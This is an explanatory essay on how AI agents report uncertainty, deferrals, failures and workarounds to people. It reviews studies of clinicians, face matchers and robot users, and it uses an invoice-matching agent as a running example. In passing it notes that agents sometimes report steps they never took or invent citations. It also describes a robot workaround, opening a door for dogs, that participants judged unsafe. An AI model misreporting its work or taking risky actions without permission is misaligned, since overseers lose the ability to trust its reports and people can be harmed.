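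The total benefit of deferring was also small for these participants. If the model is right on 57.7% of the deferred pictures, the participants' accuracy without any message comes to about 60%, two points better than the model's. Two points on 1% of the pictures is two extra right answers in every 10,000. Mentioning the deferral adds 3.5 points, which would almost triple that gain, but it would still be tiny. Experienced volunteers might do better than these participants, who had practised on ten pictures, and Bondi and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for other data or more expert people. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, although the details differed.

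There is also evidence in favour of showing the answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to find the best way to divide decisions between people and an AI. The best policy let the AI decide when it was confident, and gave people the uncertain cases along with the AI's prediction. But showing the prediction added a negligible benefit beyond that of dividing the cases this way. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information.

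*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found the same underweighting among professional radiologists, along with a mistake that fits Bondi and colleagues' explanation. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent. If the same shadow on a scan misleads both the radiologist and the AI, the radiologist takes their agreement as extra confirmation and counts the same evidence twice. Hiding the prediction prevents this, but it also withholds anything the AI detected that the radiologist missed.

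### "The model defers to you"

Designers often estimate the benefit of deferral without testing it on anyone. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* simulated a screening programme in which an AI passed both suspicious and uncertain scans to a radiologist without showing its classification. The simulation used decisions that radiologists had already made without AI. This method assumes that a doctor who knows an AI has passed on a scan will decide as if there were no AI.

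*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The cases came from real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure, a severe difficulty breathing. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease. A patient may have any combination of them, so each case required three diagnoses and three treatment decisions.

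Each clinician judged three patients without AI and then six with it. The AI gave each possible cause a score from 0 to 100. For 125 of the clinicians, it showed every score, including the wrong ones. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and could still see the rest. These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was wrong, together with a few on which it was right but would have deferred:

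| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Conditions diagnosed when absent | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Conditions present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When the AI withheld its bad predictions, clinicians' diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its level without AI. Clinicians still benefited from the good predictions on the remaining conditions, where their diagnoses were right 80% of the time without AI, 85% when they saw every prediction and 86% when the AI withheld the bad ones.

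The recovery came entirely from fewer false alarms. Compared with no AI, clinicians who saw the deferral message missed 18% more diagnoses (46% against 39%) and 35% more treatments (42% against 31%). Only the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Hiding a wrong prediction was no better than showing it at preventing missed treatments. Jabbour and colleagues point out that leaving a patient with respiratory failure untreated may do more harm than treating one unnecessarily, so a hospital might reasonably care more about the last row of the table than the first.

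A real system would probably do worse, because the deferral in this study was close to perfect. The researchers knew every patient's diagnosis and used it to decide which predictions to hide. They withheld all the wrong ones, and only about 11% of those they withheld were right. A hospital's system would have to rely on its own confidence, so it would show some wrong predictions made with high confidence. Clinicians who saw them would do about as badly as those in the middle column. The system would also withhold more right predictions that could have helped.

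### What people take silence to mean

Clinicians in the deferral group missed more treatments even though they had received an explanation of the message. Before going on, they had also had to select a statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" and that they should make their own assessment.

Jabbour and colleagues suggest two reasons. Clinicians may have read the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent, despite the explanation. Or they may have given more thought to the conditions with a visible score because those came to mind more easily. The experiment can't distinguish between the two. Among clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before, the rate of missed treatments rose by only 2 points when the AI deferred, compared with 13 points among those who had not. That suggests people can learn what the message means, but the experienced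 group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not test the difference for significance.

When a system defers because it is unsure, it is usually a mistake to take the missing answer as "probably not". In this study, the AI counted a patient as positive for COPD only if the patient's score was in the top 8%, because about 8% of patients had the disease. A borderline patient would therefore score higher than roughly nine in ten others. If a system withheld its answer about that patient, the doctor would have good reason to look harder for COPD.

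The message may have worked better for the wildlife pictures because each one involved a single question, so nothing else on the screen drew attention away from the deferred decision. The clerk's ledger is more like the clinicians' screen. She would see ten blanks among 185 completed matches, and could easily conclude that the agent had searched for those orders and found that they didn't exist. She might then refuse to pay ten genuine invoices.

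Withholding advice in some cases can also change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal finance decisions. Each person chose an option, saw the AI's message and could then change their choice. One group learned that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help, and on two of the first six decisions it displayed "No advice available." The other group received advice every time. On the last two decisions, both groups received advice, and the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

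People who rated their own financial skill highly accepted this later advice 53.3% of the time if the AI had sometimes stayed silent and 38.2% if it had not. Everyone else accepted it slightly less often after silences (68.1% against 73.4%), though that difference could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues think the silences spared confident people some of the effort of comparing each recommendation with their own judgement. But when the AI stayed silent for one group, it recommended that the other group switch to an alternative, even if their own choice was already just as good, and this could have led confident people to start ignoring its advice.

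All the advice in this experiment was sound, and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it, so accepting more of it was always safe. For the clerk, accepting more matches would be safe only when those matches are right. If ten deferrals make her more willing to accept the other 185 matches, they also make her less likely to notice a mistyped order number among them.

### Showing the answer after a first decision

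A compromise is for the system to show its answer only after the person has made an initial decision. This keeps the answer from biasing their first judgement and still lets them benefit from anything the system detected that they missed.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of delaying answers from an AI that was right on 92.5% of face pairs. In one experiment, 80 people could ask for the AI's answer whenever they wanted. They asked on about a quarter of the pairs, and their overall accuracy was no different from when the answer appeared at once. People tended to ask when they were unsure and then to follow the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided the AI's mistakes but missed its correct answers.

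In another experiment, 86 people first decided alone and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs. They could then change their minds. The table shows errors as a share of all decisions.

| Type of error | Answer shown at once | Answer shown after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct AI answer | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong AI answer | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the same mistake as the AI, so never saw its answer | (none) | 1.92% |
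| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

The delay more than halved the number of wrong answers people accepted after seeing them, but it created a new kind of error that was more common than the wrong answers they still accepted. When a person and the AI make the same mistake, no disagreement prompts the person to look again. This happened on about a quarter of the pairs the AI got wrong. The total number of errors fell slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant.

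People were also reluctant to change a decision they had already made. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they kept their own about 41% of the time. They felt more confident when they rejected wrong advice than when they accepted right advice. Kokje and colleagues conclude that a delay is better suited to settings such as passport control, where accepting an AI's error can be serious, than to work where speed matters more or the AI is much more accurate than people.

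Kokje and colleagues also discuss *To Trust or to Think*, an influential 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos on choices about nutrition. It compared showing an AI's explanations immediately with several designs meant to make people think first, including one in which they had to ask for the explanation. Taken together, these designs reduced over-reliance. Because Buçinca and colleagues combined the results, the experiment doesn't show whether making people ask for the explanation would have worked alone.

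In the census experiment by Ma and colleagues, delaying the AI's answer and withholding it led to almost the same accuracy. According to *Should I stay or should I show?*, people could still see the AI's explanation when the answer was withheld, so they still had some help.

### A short list of possible answers

A system can also give partial information by listing possible answers without indicating which is most likely. Researchers call such a list a prediction set. Conformal prediction, a common method for producing one, uses past cases to determine how long the list must be.

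Suppose the agent has records of 99 earlier invoices that arrived without an order number and that the clerk later matched to the correct orders. For each one, it calculates the difference between the invoice amount and the correct order's amount. It sorts the 99 differences from smallest to largest, and the 90th is $12. When a new invoice arrives without an order number, the agent lists every open order from that supplier within $12 of the invoice. If new invoices resemble the old ones, the list will include the correct order at least 90% of the time. The length of the list also shows how doubtful the case is, from a single order that leaves the clerk little to decide to eight orders that the amount barely helps to tell apart.

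The 90% is an average over all invoices. The lists might include the right order 95% of the time for most suppliers but only half the time for one that adds delivery charges to its bills. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) deals with a similar problem in identifying species from photographs, where lists that work well on average can fail for rare species. One of its methods improved results for the species that had done worst but made them slightly worse for those that had done best.

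The same paper simulates two kinds of user. One always recognizes the right answer if it is on the list, and the other picks from the list at random. With a list of three orders that includes the right one 90% of the time, the first user is right 90% of the time and the second only 30%. The agent's single guesses were right 60% of the time, so a person who can't tell the orders apart would do much better to accept the guess. The clerk is probably closer to the first kind of user, since she can compare the goods on each order with those on the invoice or ask whoever placed the order.

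Neither of these users is a real person, and real people's behaviour is harder to predict. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) suggests that a list may be better than a single answer with a percentage at conveying that several answers fit the facts. But it points out that there is no clearly best way to use a list, and that researchers don't yet clearly understand how lists affect decisions compared with other ways of showing doubt. A list also doesn't fully remove the bias that motivates this view, because about one time in ten the right order won't be on it, and the clerk may not think to look elsewhere.

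### The message the invoice agent would send

Following this view, the agent would leave the ten doubtful invoices unmatched and keep its guesses to itself:

> I matched 185 of the 200 invoices. **I am leaving 10 invoices for you to match** (12, 31, 54, 79, 88, 102, 120, 143, 167 and 188) because they have no order number and you are more likely than I am to find the right orders. I have entered nothing in the ledger for these 10, but that does not mean their orders are missing. After you choose an order for an invoice, I can tell you whether I would have chosen the same one. I could not open the other 5 invoices.

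The clinicians' results are the reason for the bold sentence about missing orders, but they also suggest that one sentence may not be enough. Marking each of the ten ledger lines "order not yet chosen" instead of leaving it blank might help. For an invoice with only a few plausible orders, the agent could also list them from lowest to highest number, such as "Invoice 88 could belong to order 4127, 4130 or 4166," so that the clerk can't tell which one it would have chosen.

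Holding back the guesses gives the clerk more work at first. Suppose she needs five minutes to check a proposed match and fifteen to find an order from scratch. With the guesses, she spends 50 minutes checking all ten and 60 finding the right orders for the four that are wrong, or 110 minutes in all. Without them, she spends 150. But if a plausible guess leads her to approve one wrong match, she skips a fifteen-minute search and later spends an hour correcting the mistake, which brings her total with the guesses to 155. So holding back the guesses saves time if seeing them would cause even one such mistake, provided she can find the right orders on her own. If she can only choose the nearest amount, she will make the same ten guesses as the agent, and four will still be wrong.

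Like the message with percentages, this one leaves out why the other five files wouldn't open and what the agent has already tried.

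## Explaining what went wrong and what was tried

The clerk's next step depends on why the agent couldn't open the five invoice files. If the files need passwords or are damaged, she has to write to the suppliers. If the agent lacks permission to read them, a colleague in IT can fix that in a minute.

No confidence figure contains this information. An agent could give a perfectly calibrated 2% chance of opening the files on another attempt and still not tell her which of the three problems she has. Suppose the three are equally likely and each remedy takes a day to try. Finding the right one would take her one to three days, or two on average, but only one day with a correct explanation.

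It also helps her to know what the agent tried. If it has already searched the suppliers' folders for other copies, she doesn't have to repeat the search, which would take her 50 minutes at ten minutes a file. Knowing what worked also narrows down the cause. If the agent opened 195 other files in the same place, the problem probably isn't a lack of permission.

### The reason and the last completed step

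Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, tested which of these details help people with no training in robotics. Their simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail while moving its arm, detecting the object or navigating. An earlier version of the research, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2020), *Explainable AI for System Failures*, gives two possible causes for each:

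| What failed | Possible causes |
|---|---|
| Moving the arm | The object is too far away, or too close to other objects |
| Detecting the object | The object isn't where the robot is looking, or something is hiding it |
| Navigating | The robot is lost, or its motors are malfunctioning |

An onlooker can see some of these problems, such as a carton out of reach, but not faults in the robot's own hardware or software.

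Participants in the 2021 experiment first watched the robot succeed three times. They then saw six failures without any explanation, one for each cause, and said what had gone wrong and how to fix it. Das and colleagues recruited 80 people online but excluded ten who got every one of these cases right, since they were probably not novices. The other 70 went on to twelve more failures in five groups, each with a different kind of message. When another object hid the one the robot wanted, the messages were roughly these:

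| Content of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| No explanation | (none) |
| Failed action | Robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action and reason | Robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Last completed step and failed action | Robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one. |
| Last completed step, failed action and reason | Robot finished scanning the objects here but could not find the right one because it is hidden from view. |

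The researchers measured how much each person improved at identifying the cause between the six unexplained failures and the twelve later ones. People who saw a message with a reason improved more than people who saw a message without one (p = 0.014) or no explanation (p = 0.0012).

The case for adding the last completed step is weaker. People who saw it also improved more than people who saw no explanation (p = 0.003), but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over messages that left it out. They recommend including both details because the fullest message most improved people's ability to find the cause. They think this message is especially valuable for faults that people can't see, where it worked better than no explanation (p = 0.0018). But it also helped with visible faults, and they analysed the two kinds separately, so the experiment doesn't show that it helped more with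 hidden ones.

The results for choosing a remedy were less clear. Neither the reason nor the last step had a significant overall effect, although messages with either one did better than no explanation in direct comparisons. The fullest message significantly improved the choice of remedy only for hidden faults (p = 0.044). One likely explanation is that a message containing the reason almost states the cause, while people still have to work out the remedy. Someone who reads that the robot is lost may not know how to help it find its way. The groups were also small, with 13 to 15 people each. In the earlier version, with 45 people, messages with a reason led to significantly better choices of remedy than either the failed action alone or no explanation.

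"I could not open invoice 61" is like the robot's shortest message. Adding "because the file is encrypted" would probably help the clerk more than adding "after I downloaded it". She knows a lot about invoices, but she is as much a novice with the agent's software as these participants were with the robot.

### Asking for a particular action

If a system can identify what would solve a problem, it can ask for that instead of giving an explanation and leaving the person to work out the remedy. *Recovering from Failure by Asking for Help* (Knepper, Tellex and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that detects a robot's failures and asks aloud for what the robot needs, such as "the white table leg that is on the black table". Once the person has helped, the robot continues by itself.

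According to Das and colleagues, the requests in this research succeeded when they helped listeners pick out the right object and told them what to do. If several table legs are lying around, a listener who hears "please help" or even "please pass me the leg" could bring the wrong one. The clerk would likewise get little from "Please resolve the unread invoices," but she could act at once on "Please ask the supplier of invoice 61 for an unlocked copy."

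A request like this works only if the system is right about the remedy, and Das and colleagues wrote their explanations for cases where the robot doesn't know one. The reason is worth including even when the system does know the remedy. Suppose the supplier emailed the clerk a second copy of invoice 61 last week. If she knows the agent only needs a file it can open, she can forward that copy instead of asking the supplier for another.

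The wording of a system's question can affect the answer. Rosenthal, Dey and Veloso studied this in *How robots' questions affect the accuracy of the human responses* (2009) and published further experiments in 2012. According to Goodwin's short blog summary of the later work, *Ask The Right Question* (2012), participants were busy with timed tasks and free to ignore the robot. In one experiment, the robot led them through a building and could ask for help finding a room. It had to put its question in context to get a correct answer. People also answered more carefully when the robot expressed uncertainty, although they didn't seem to notice that it was uncertain.

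The invoice agent could follow the same advice. Instead of asking only "Which order is correct?", it could include enough detail for the clerk to answer from memory: "Invoice 88 is for printer paper and has no order number. Does it belong to order 4127, which the front office placed, or order 4130, which the warehouse placed?"

### Explaining a workaround

When a system meets an obstacle, it can often find another way to do roughly what the person asked. For example, the invoice agent matched invoices by amount when they had no order numbers. The clerk then needs to know that the agent didn't use the usual method, and why.

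Lee, Praveena and Mutlu (2024), in *REX*, studied how people judge such workarounds by household robots. Each of 162 people online read one of six stories. In one, a person asks the robot to put groceries on the kitchen counter, but someone else has told it not to use the counter because they are painting it. The robot puts the groceries on the kitchen table. Everyone saw four versions of their story and commented on each:

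| What the robot did | Action appropriate | Explanation helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, with no explanation | 24.6% | 13.5% |
| Worked around the problem and named the type of conflict | 47.5% | 58.0% |
| Also gave the reason for the conflict | 67.9% | 83.3% |
| Also gave the reason for its choice of workaround | 76.5% | 93.2% |

Many people were dissatisfied when they were told only the type of conflict. One participant, who had learned only that the request conflicted with existing rules, asked "but what rules? Why?" In about a quarter of the comments on the two fuller explanations, people mentioned another benefit, learning what the robot could do and how to word later requests. Similarly, if the agent told the clerk that one supplier had stopped printing order numbers, she could ask that supplier to start again and prevent more guesses next month.

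The last three rows differ in the explanation but not in whether the robot acted, yet approval of the action, shown in the middle column, rose by 29 points. That is reasonable if the explanation reveals good reasons for an odd choice, but a good explanation could also win approval for a bad one. The participants judged stories and didn't have to fix anything, so the experiment can't show whether fuller explanations help people repair a robot's mistakes.

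People did object to some workarounds. In one story, the robot can't walk the dogs, so it opens the back door to let them into the yard. Across the three versions with a workaround, 65% of comments called this inappropriate, mostly because of the danger to the dogs and the house. Lee and colleagues then interviewed 24 people who had talked with a physical robot about similar situations, eight for each of three kinds of risk. When safety was at risk, five of the eight didn't want the robot to attempt a repair on its own, and seven wanted a detailed explanation so that they could decide what to do. When a workaround might create extra work or expense, six of the eight wanted the robot to weigh the consequences first. If the consequences were minor, a short explanation was enough, with more detail on request.

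By that standard, the agent could enter a guess in a draft ledger with a one-line reason, but it shouldn't pay an invoice based on a guess, even if it explains the guess well.

### What reaches the next person

Customer-service software already passes unfinished work from AI agents to people. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes what three products give the human representative. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables (stored details such as a customer's account number). Intercom's Fin can provide an AI-written summary of the conversation, including what Fin attempted. Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the complete history in the email thread where the representative continues the conversation.

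Copilot Studio, Fin and Agentforce all spare customers from repeating themselves, but passing information on doesn't guarantee that the representative takes it in. Zhu, Lu and Ding note that Copilot Studio's documentation describes no test of whether the representative has understood, and that neither Fin's summary nor Agentforce's full history confirms it.

They suggest checking important hand-offs by asking the people taking over to explain what the work covers, apply what they have learned and identify what is still unresolved. They illustrate this design proposal with imagined cases, so its benefits are untested. They also warn that repeating information back correctly doesn't prove full understanding, and that checks should be in proportion to the responsibility. A quiz before every refund would be absurd, but the clerk's software could reasonably ask her just how many invoices still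 have no entry before she closes the month. If she answers "none", she has missed the five unopened files.

Even a recipient who understands the whole message can't recover what the sender left out. In *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call a common loss of this kind "confidence laundering". One part of a system makes a shaky choice and passes on only the result. The result is tidy and complete, so the next part treats it as more reliable than it is.

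Suppose invoice 88 is for $1,000, and the supplier has open orders for $990 and $1,011. The agent picks the $990 order because it is one dollar closer. On another invoice for $1,000, the only open orders are for $1,000 and $4,000, so the choice is easy. The ledger shows a single order number for each choice. The clerk could notice that $990 doesn't equal $1,000, but she couldn't see from the entry that another order was almost as close.

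A confidence score would restore some of the lost doubt, but Shi and colleagues argue that it isn't enough, because it can show that a result is risky without showing why or what to do about it. An ambiguous request requires asking the user a question, while a weak search requires searching again. The agent might be 60% sure of one match because two orders are nearly tied, in which case the clerk should compare the goods on the two orders. It might be 60% sure of another because the scan is blurred, and then she should find the original invoice. This is a strong argument for giving reasons even when the percentages are accurate.

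Shi and colleagues also tested how well different forms of communication preserve a model's uncertainty. They had a small language model answer each question several times and used the disagreement among its answers to measure its uncertainty. They then tried to recover that uncertainty from the answer alone, a score, a written description and the model's internal activity, which worked best. A clerk can't read a model's internal activity, and Shi and colleagues recommend pairing it with a summary that people can interpret. Their other test is more encouraging for ordinary messages, because including a signal of uncertainty when one model passed work to another reduced the second model's overconfidence in every case they tried.

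### Separate messages for declining, asking and handing over

Software often has no standard way to record that an agent declined to decide or was waiting for an answer. Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026), in *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, propose one. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that programs exchange, and this draft has separate messages for several situations that otherwise look alike:

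| Message | What it does | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Records that the agent has declined to decide | Invoice 140 is above the amount I may match without approval. |
| "Whisper" | Asks a narrow question with set options, a deadline and a default | Does invoice 88 belong to order 4127 or 4130? If I have no answer by 3 p.m., I will leave it unmatched. |
| Hand-off | Transfers unfinished work | Invoices 23, 61, 97, 134 and 176 are now yours. Here is what I have tried. |

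CHAP requires software to distinguish a deliberate refusal to decide from silence, a timeout, a failure or a low-confidence answer. Confusing these can do harm. The clinicians who missed needed treatments when an AI deferred may have taken the missing score to mean that the patient didn't have the condition. But separate messages help only if users can see the difference, which the clerk can't do if her ledger shows both a refusal and a crash as a blank cell.

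The default in a "whisper" also needs care. If the agent leaves invoice 88 unmatched when the clerk doesn't reply by the deadline, the only harm is a delay. But if it accepts the guess by default, it treats her silence as approval, when she may just have been at lunch.

CHAP keeps every accepted message in a log where entries can be added but not changed, so someone who takes over later can trace what happened. The log can also record people's corrections, such as when the clerk moves invoice 88 from order 4127 to order 4130. It can store the change, her name and her reason, perhaps that this supplier adds delivery charges, and show whether she replaced the agent's decision or only improved how the agent expressed it. The next clerk, or whoever maintains the agent, can then read an explanation of the agent's mistake from someone who understood it.

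The protocol can't ensure that a message is true. Shahid and colleagues say it offers no defence against an agent that invents a citation or a person who approves work without reading it. The confidence figure in a message comes straight from the model, and the operator is responsible for calibrating it. CHAP is still a draft, and its published tests check whether software follows the rules, not whether the messages help a clerk decide.

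### Full history or a summary

A full history takes time to read. If the agent logs three lines for each invoice, the clerk gets 600 lines, only 45 of which concern the fifteen invoices that need her attention. A summary is quicker to read, but it contains only what the agent selected as relevant. If all five locked files came through a new supplier website and the summary omits this, she loses the best clue to the cause. Agents also sometimes report steps they never took.

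In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) compared ways of handing a task from one AI model to another partway through. They used 500 real software problems and a weaker and a stronger model from each of the Claude and GPT families. The second model always received the files as the first had left them, along with the full history, a summary or no history.

The table shows how much of the gap between the two models' success rates each hand-off closed. A score of 0% means the pair did only as well as the weaker model alone, and 100% means it matched the stronger one.

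| What the second model received | Weaker to stronger, Claude | Weaker to stronger, GPT | Stronger to weaker, Claude | Stronger to weaker, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 47% | 36% | 50% | 79% |
| Summary by the first model | 60% | 40% | 56% | 72% |
| Summary by the second model | 49% | 40% | 42% | 75% |
| No history | 64% | 84% | 28% | 53% |

Ganz and colleagues found that stronger models taking over from weaker ones did best when they never saw the earlier model's history, while weaker models taking over from stronger ones did worst without it. They conclude that the history hinders a stronger successor but helps a weaker one. With the Claude models, passing the full history to the stronger model cost $1.61 per problem, while discarding the weaker model's work and starting again cost $0.90 and solved more problems.

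Unlike language models, people can skim a history, skip parts of it or come back to it later. Still, the pattern fits the evidence that a system's wrong answers can mislead people who would have done better alone. The clerk probably has more information than the agent about which order a delivery of paper belongs to, so a long account of how it chose order 4127 may hinder her. But she needs the agent's record of the locked files, because she has less information about them than it does.

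The experiment also didn't separate the plain facts in each history, such as "I tried this file twice," from the first model's theories about the problem. The facts seem much less likely to mislead, and they save the next person from repeating work. A sensible compromise is a short note with those facts and a link to the log entries for the fifteen invoices. The people Lee and colleagues interviewed wanted something similar for minor problems, with a brief account first and the details if they asked.

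### When the explanation is wrong

A wrong explanation leads the person to try the wrong remedy. Das and colleagues ran into this problem when they automated their messages. They trained a small neural network to turn data from the robot into an explanation containing the last step, the failure and the reason. They trained ten versions on simulations of the kitchen and tested them on an office, where the versions produced exactly the right explanation 82% of the time on average.

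Some of its mistakes would have misled people badly. It confused objects that were too far away with objects that were too close to others, and it sometimes attributed faults in the robot's motor control to the object's position. Someone who believed that explanation would move the object closer and find that the robot still didn't move.

Das and colleagues then tested 41 new participants, showing some of them explanations from the best version. Those participants were significantly better at identifying causes than people without explanations, and about as good as people who saw hand-written ones. Their improvement in choosing remedies fell just short of significance (p = 0.060). The results are promising, but with groups of 12 to 15 people, a moderate difference between the network's explanations and the hand-written ones could easily go undetected. The study also provides little evidence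 about how people cope with a wrong explanation, because even at the average error rate only about two of the twelve each person saw would have been wrong, and the best version presumably made fewer mistakes.

How much a wrong explanation matters depends on the consequences of acting on it. If a correct explanation saves the clerk 15 minutes of investigation and a wrong one wastes five minutes on a remedy that obviously fails, explanations save time overall when more than 25% of them are right. But if a wrong one leads her to enter an invoice that is already in the ledger, and the duplicate takes two hours to find and undo, explanations have to be right 89% of the time to be useful. A system that is right 82% of the time would therefore save time in the first case but do harm in the second.

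People may not be suspicious enough to catch the errors. In the 2020 experiment by Das and colleagues, any explanation made people more confident that they knew which action had failed, and made finding a solution feel easier. Even messages that named only the failed action had these effects, although people who saw them chose worse remedies than people who also saw the reason. People can also rely on an explanation instead of checking, as when those who saw a diagram of a model's reasoning opened fewer of its sources.

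Language models can write a fluent reason for almost any failure, which may make people more likely to mistake a guess for a fact. An agent can reduce this risk by separating what it observed from what it inferred. If it can't open a supplier's file, it can tell the clerk that the program reported the file as encrypted. If it adds that the supplier may have started using passwords, it should make clear that this is a guess. The agent can also recommend a remedy that works whichever explanation is right. A new, unlocked copy solves the problem whether the original file has a password or is damaged, while a password helps only if the file is locked.

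### A hand-off note for the invoices

A note that follows this advice might read:

> I matched 185 of the 200 invoices by supplier, order number and amount. The other 15 need your attention. I have not paid any invoices.
>
> **I could not open 5 files** (invoices 23, 61, 97, 134 and 176). The program reported that they are encrypted, so they probably need passwords, but I can't rule out damage. I tried each file twice and searched the suppliers' folders for other copies, but found none. I have not contacted the suppliers. **Could you ask them for new, unlocked copies?** These will work whether the files are locked or damaged. I suggest starting with invoice 61, because the supplier's email gives its amount as $90,000. When you save the copies in the invoice folder, I will match them.
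>
> **I guessed the orders for 10 invoices** (12, 31, 54, 79, 88, 102, 120, 143, 167 and 188) because they have no order number. I chose the open order from the same supplier with the nearest amount, and marked each match "provisional" in the ledger. The amounts differ noticeably on invoices 31, 102, 167 and 188. For invoice 88, orders 4127 and 4130 are almost equally close. I have not compared the goods. **Could you compare the goods on each invoice and order** before you confirm a match? If no order fits, I suggest asking whoever received the goods.
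>
> The log entries for these 15 invoices list everything I tried.

The clerk can read this in about a minute and write to the five suppliers straight away. She knows which search she needn't repeat and which checks nobody has made. If a supplier replies that its file has no password, she will know that the agent's theory was wrong and that she should still ask for a new copy.

The note leaves out most of the agent's reasoning and all 185 routine matches. It does include where to find the guesses, which could bias her as she looks for the right orders. If that risk matters more than the time the guesses save, the agent can leave those ten lines marked "order not yet chosen" and keep the rest of the explanation. With either version, she would get no warning about the mistyped order number.

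## Telling people in advance where the system fails

The clerk could find the mistyped order number by comparing the goods on all 185 confident matches, but at five minutes each that would take more than fifteen hours. If she knew beforehand which invoices the agent tends to get wrong without noticing, she could check only those.

A warning in advance also reaches people while they have time to absorb it. An operator whose robot is heading for a crater can't stop to study what the robot does badly. Ordinary experience doesn't teach people where to expect failures either. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) points out that people see language models write poems and answer intricate questions, and assume that the models won't get simple arithmetic wrong. AI systems often fail in ways that people don't, so a guess that would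 be reasonable about a colleague may be wrong about a model.

### A robot's forecast of its own success

Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, tested a simple kind of warning. They had 155 people online guide a simulated robot across a map to a goal. People could steer the robot or let it drive itself, and could switch at any time. Debris knocked the robot off course when it drove itself. People started each task with five points and lost a tenth of a point for each step of manual driving. Giving up lost them three points, and falling into a crater ended the task and lost them all five.

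On some tasks, people saw a forecast such as "the green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". Some participants got forecasts that the robot had calculated, and others got forecasts that the researchers had picked at random.

Teams with calculated forecasts fell into craters significantly less often than teams with no forecast. They also gave up more often, so some of the improvement may have come from abandoning hard tasks. People steered more when the forecast was "bad" or "very bad" and left more of the driving to the robot when it was "good" or "very good", as this view predicts. They tended to follow the random forecasts too. A wrong forecast can therefore do harm, because people have little other information before a task begins.

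### How the robot calculates the forecast

The robot used a method called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence. It simulated the task 100 times and scored each run. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, ending in a crater lost 100, and each step lost 1. Suppose 80 runs reach the goal in 30 steps, for 70 points each, and 20 end in a crater after 10 steps, for minus 110 each.

A person chooses the lowest acceptable score, which Conlon and colleagues set at zero. The robot multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results above and below that minimum separately, and compares the two totals. Here the 100 runs have 5,600 points above zero and 2,200 below it, a ratio of about 2.5 to 1, so the forecast is favourable. The robot converts this comparison to a scale from −1 to 1, and then to one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". Because the size of each result counts as well as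 its frequency, a robot that usually succeeds but sometimes fails disastrously can still get a poor forecast.

The likely result is only one of five factors in the full method, which Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, describe. In plain terms, the factors are these questions:

| Question about the system | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Has it understood what the person wants? | Should it match invoices for part of an order? |
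| Is its picture of the world accurate? | Is its list of open orders up to date? |
| Is its way of solving the problem good enough? | Is the nearest amount a sound way to choose an order? |
| Are the likely results acceptable? | Will it match at least 190 of the 200 correctly? |
| How has it done on similar tasks? | How many matches did the clerk correct last month? |

Israelsen and colleagues work out detailed calculations for the third and fourth questions and leave the others mostly to future research. Their method still saves a lot of labour compared with an earlier approach in which experts had to assign a confidence value to every scenario the system might meet (*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment*, 2022).

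The robot in the experiment ran its simulations on the map it was about to cross, with the same craters and debris. The invoice agent can only practise on old invoices, because nobody yet knows the right answers for this month's. Its forecast will be good only if the new invoices resemble the old ones.

### Which weaknesses are worth teaching

The clerk can't tell from a forecast for the whole job which invoices to check. She can do that only if the agent's errors fall into patterns she can learn. They may, since *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) found that these models' errors cluster instead of spreading evenly over everything that could go wrong.

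Stringham and colleagues use two measures to decide whether a pattern is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers that fit the pattern divided by the number of right answers that fit it.

Suppose someone tests the invoice agent on 2,000 old invoices with known orders, and it gets 50 wrong. Three possible patterns might look like this:

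| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order number | 40 | 60 | 80% | 0.67 |
| From Northfield, a supplier that bills the same amount for many orders | 8 | 32 | 16% | 0.25 |
| Over $500 | 40 | 1,400 | 80% | 0.03 |

The first pattern is clearly worth teaching. The third covers just as many errors, but teaching it would send the clerk to check 1,400 correct matches. She needs to know about Northfield, despite its fairly low error ratio, because its mistyped order numbers lead to wrong matches that look perfect. Only about four of her 200 invoices will come from Northfield, and she can compare the goods on those in 20 minutes.

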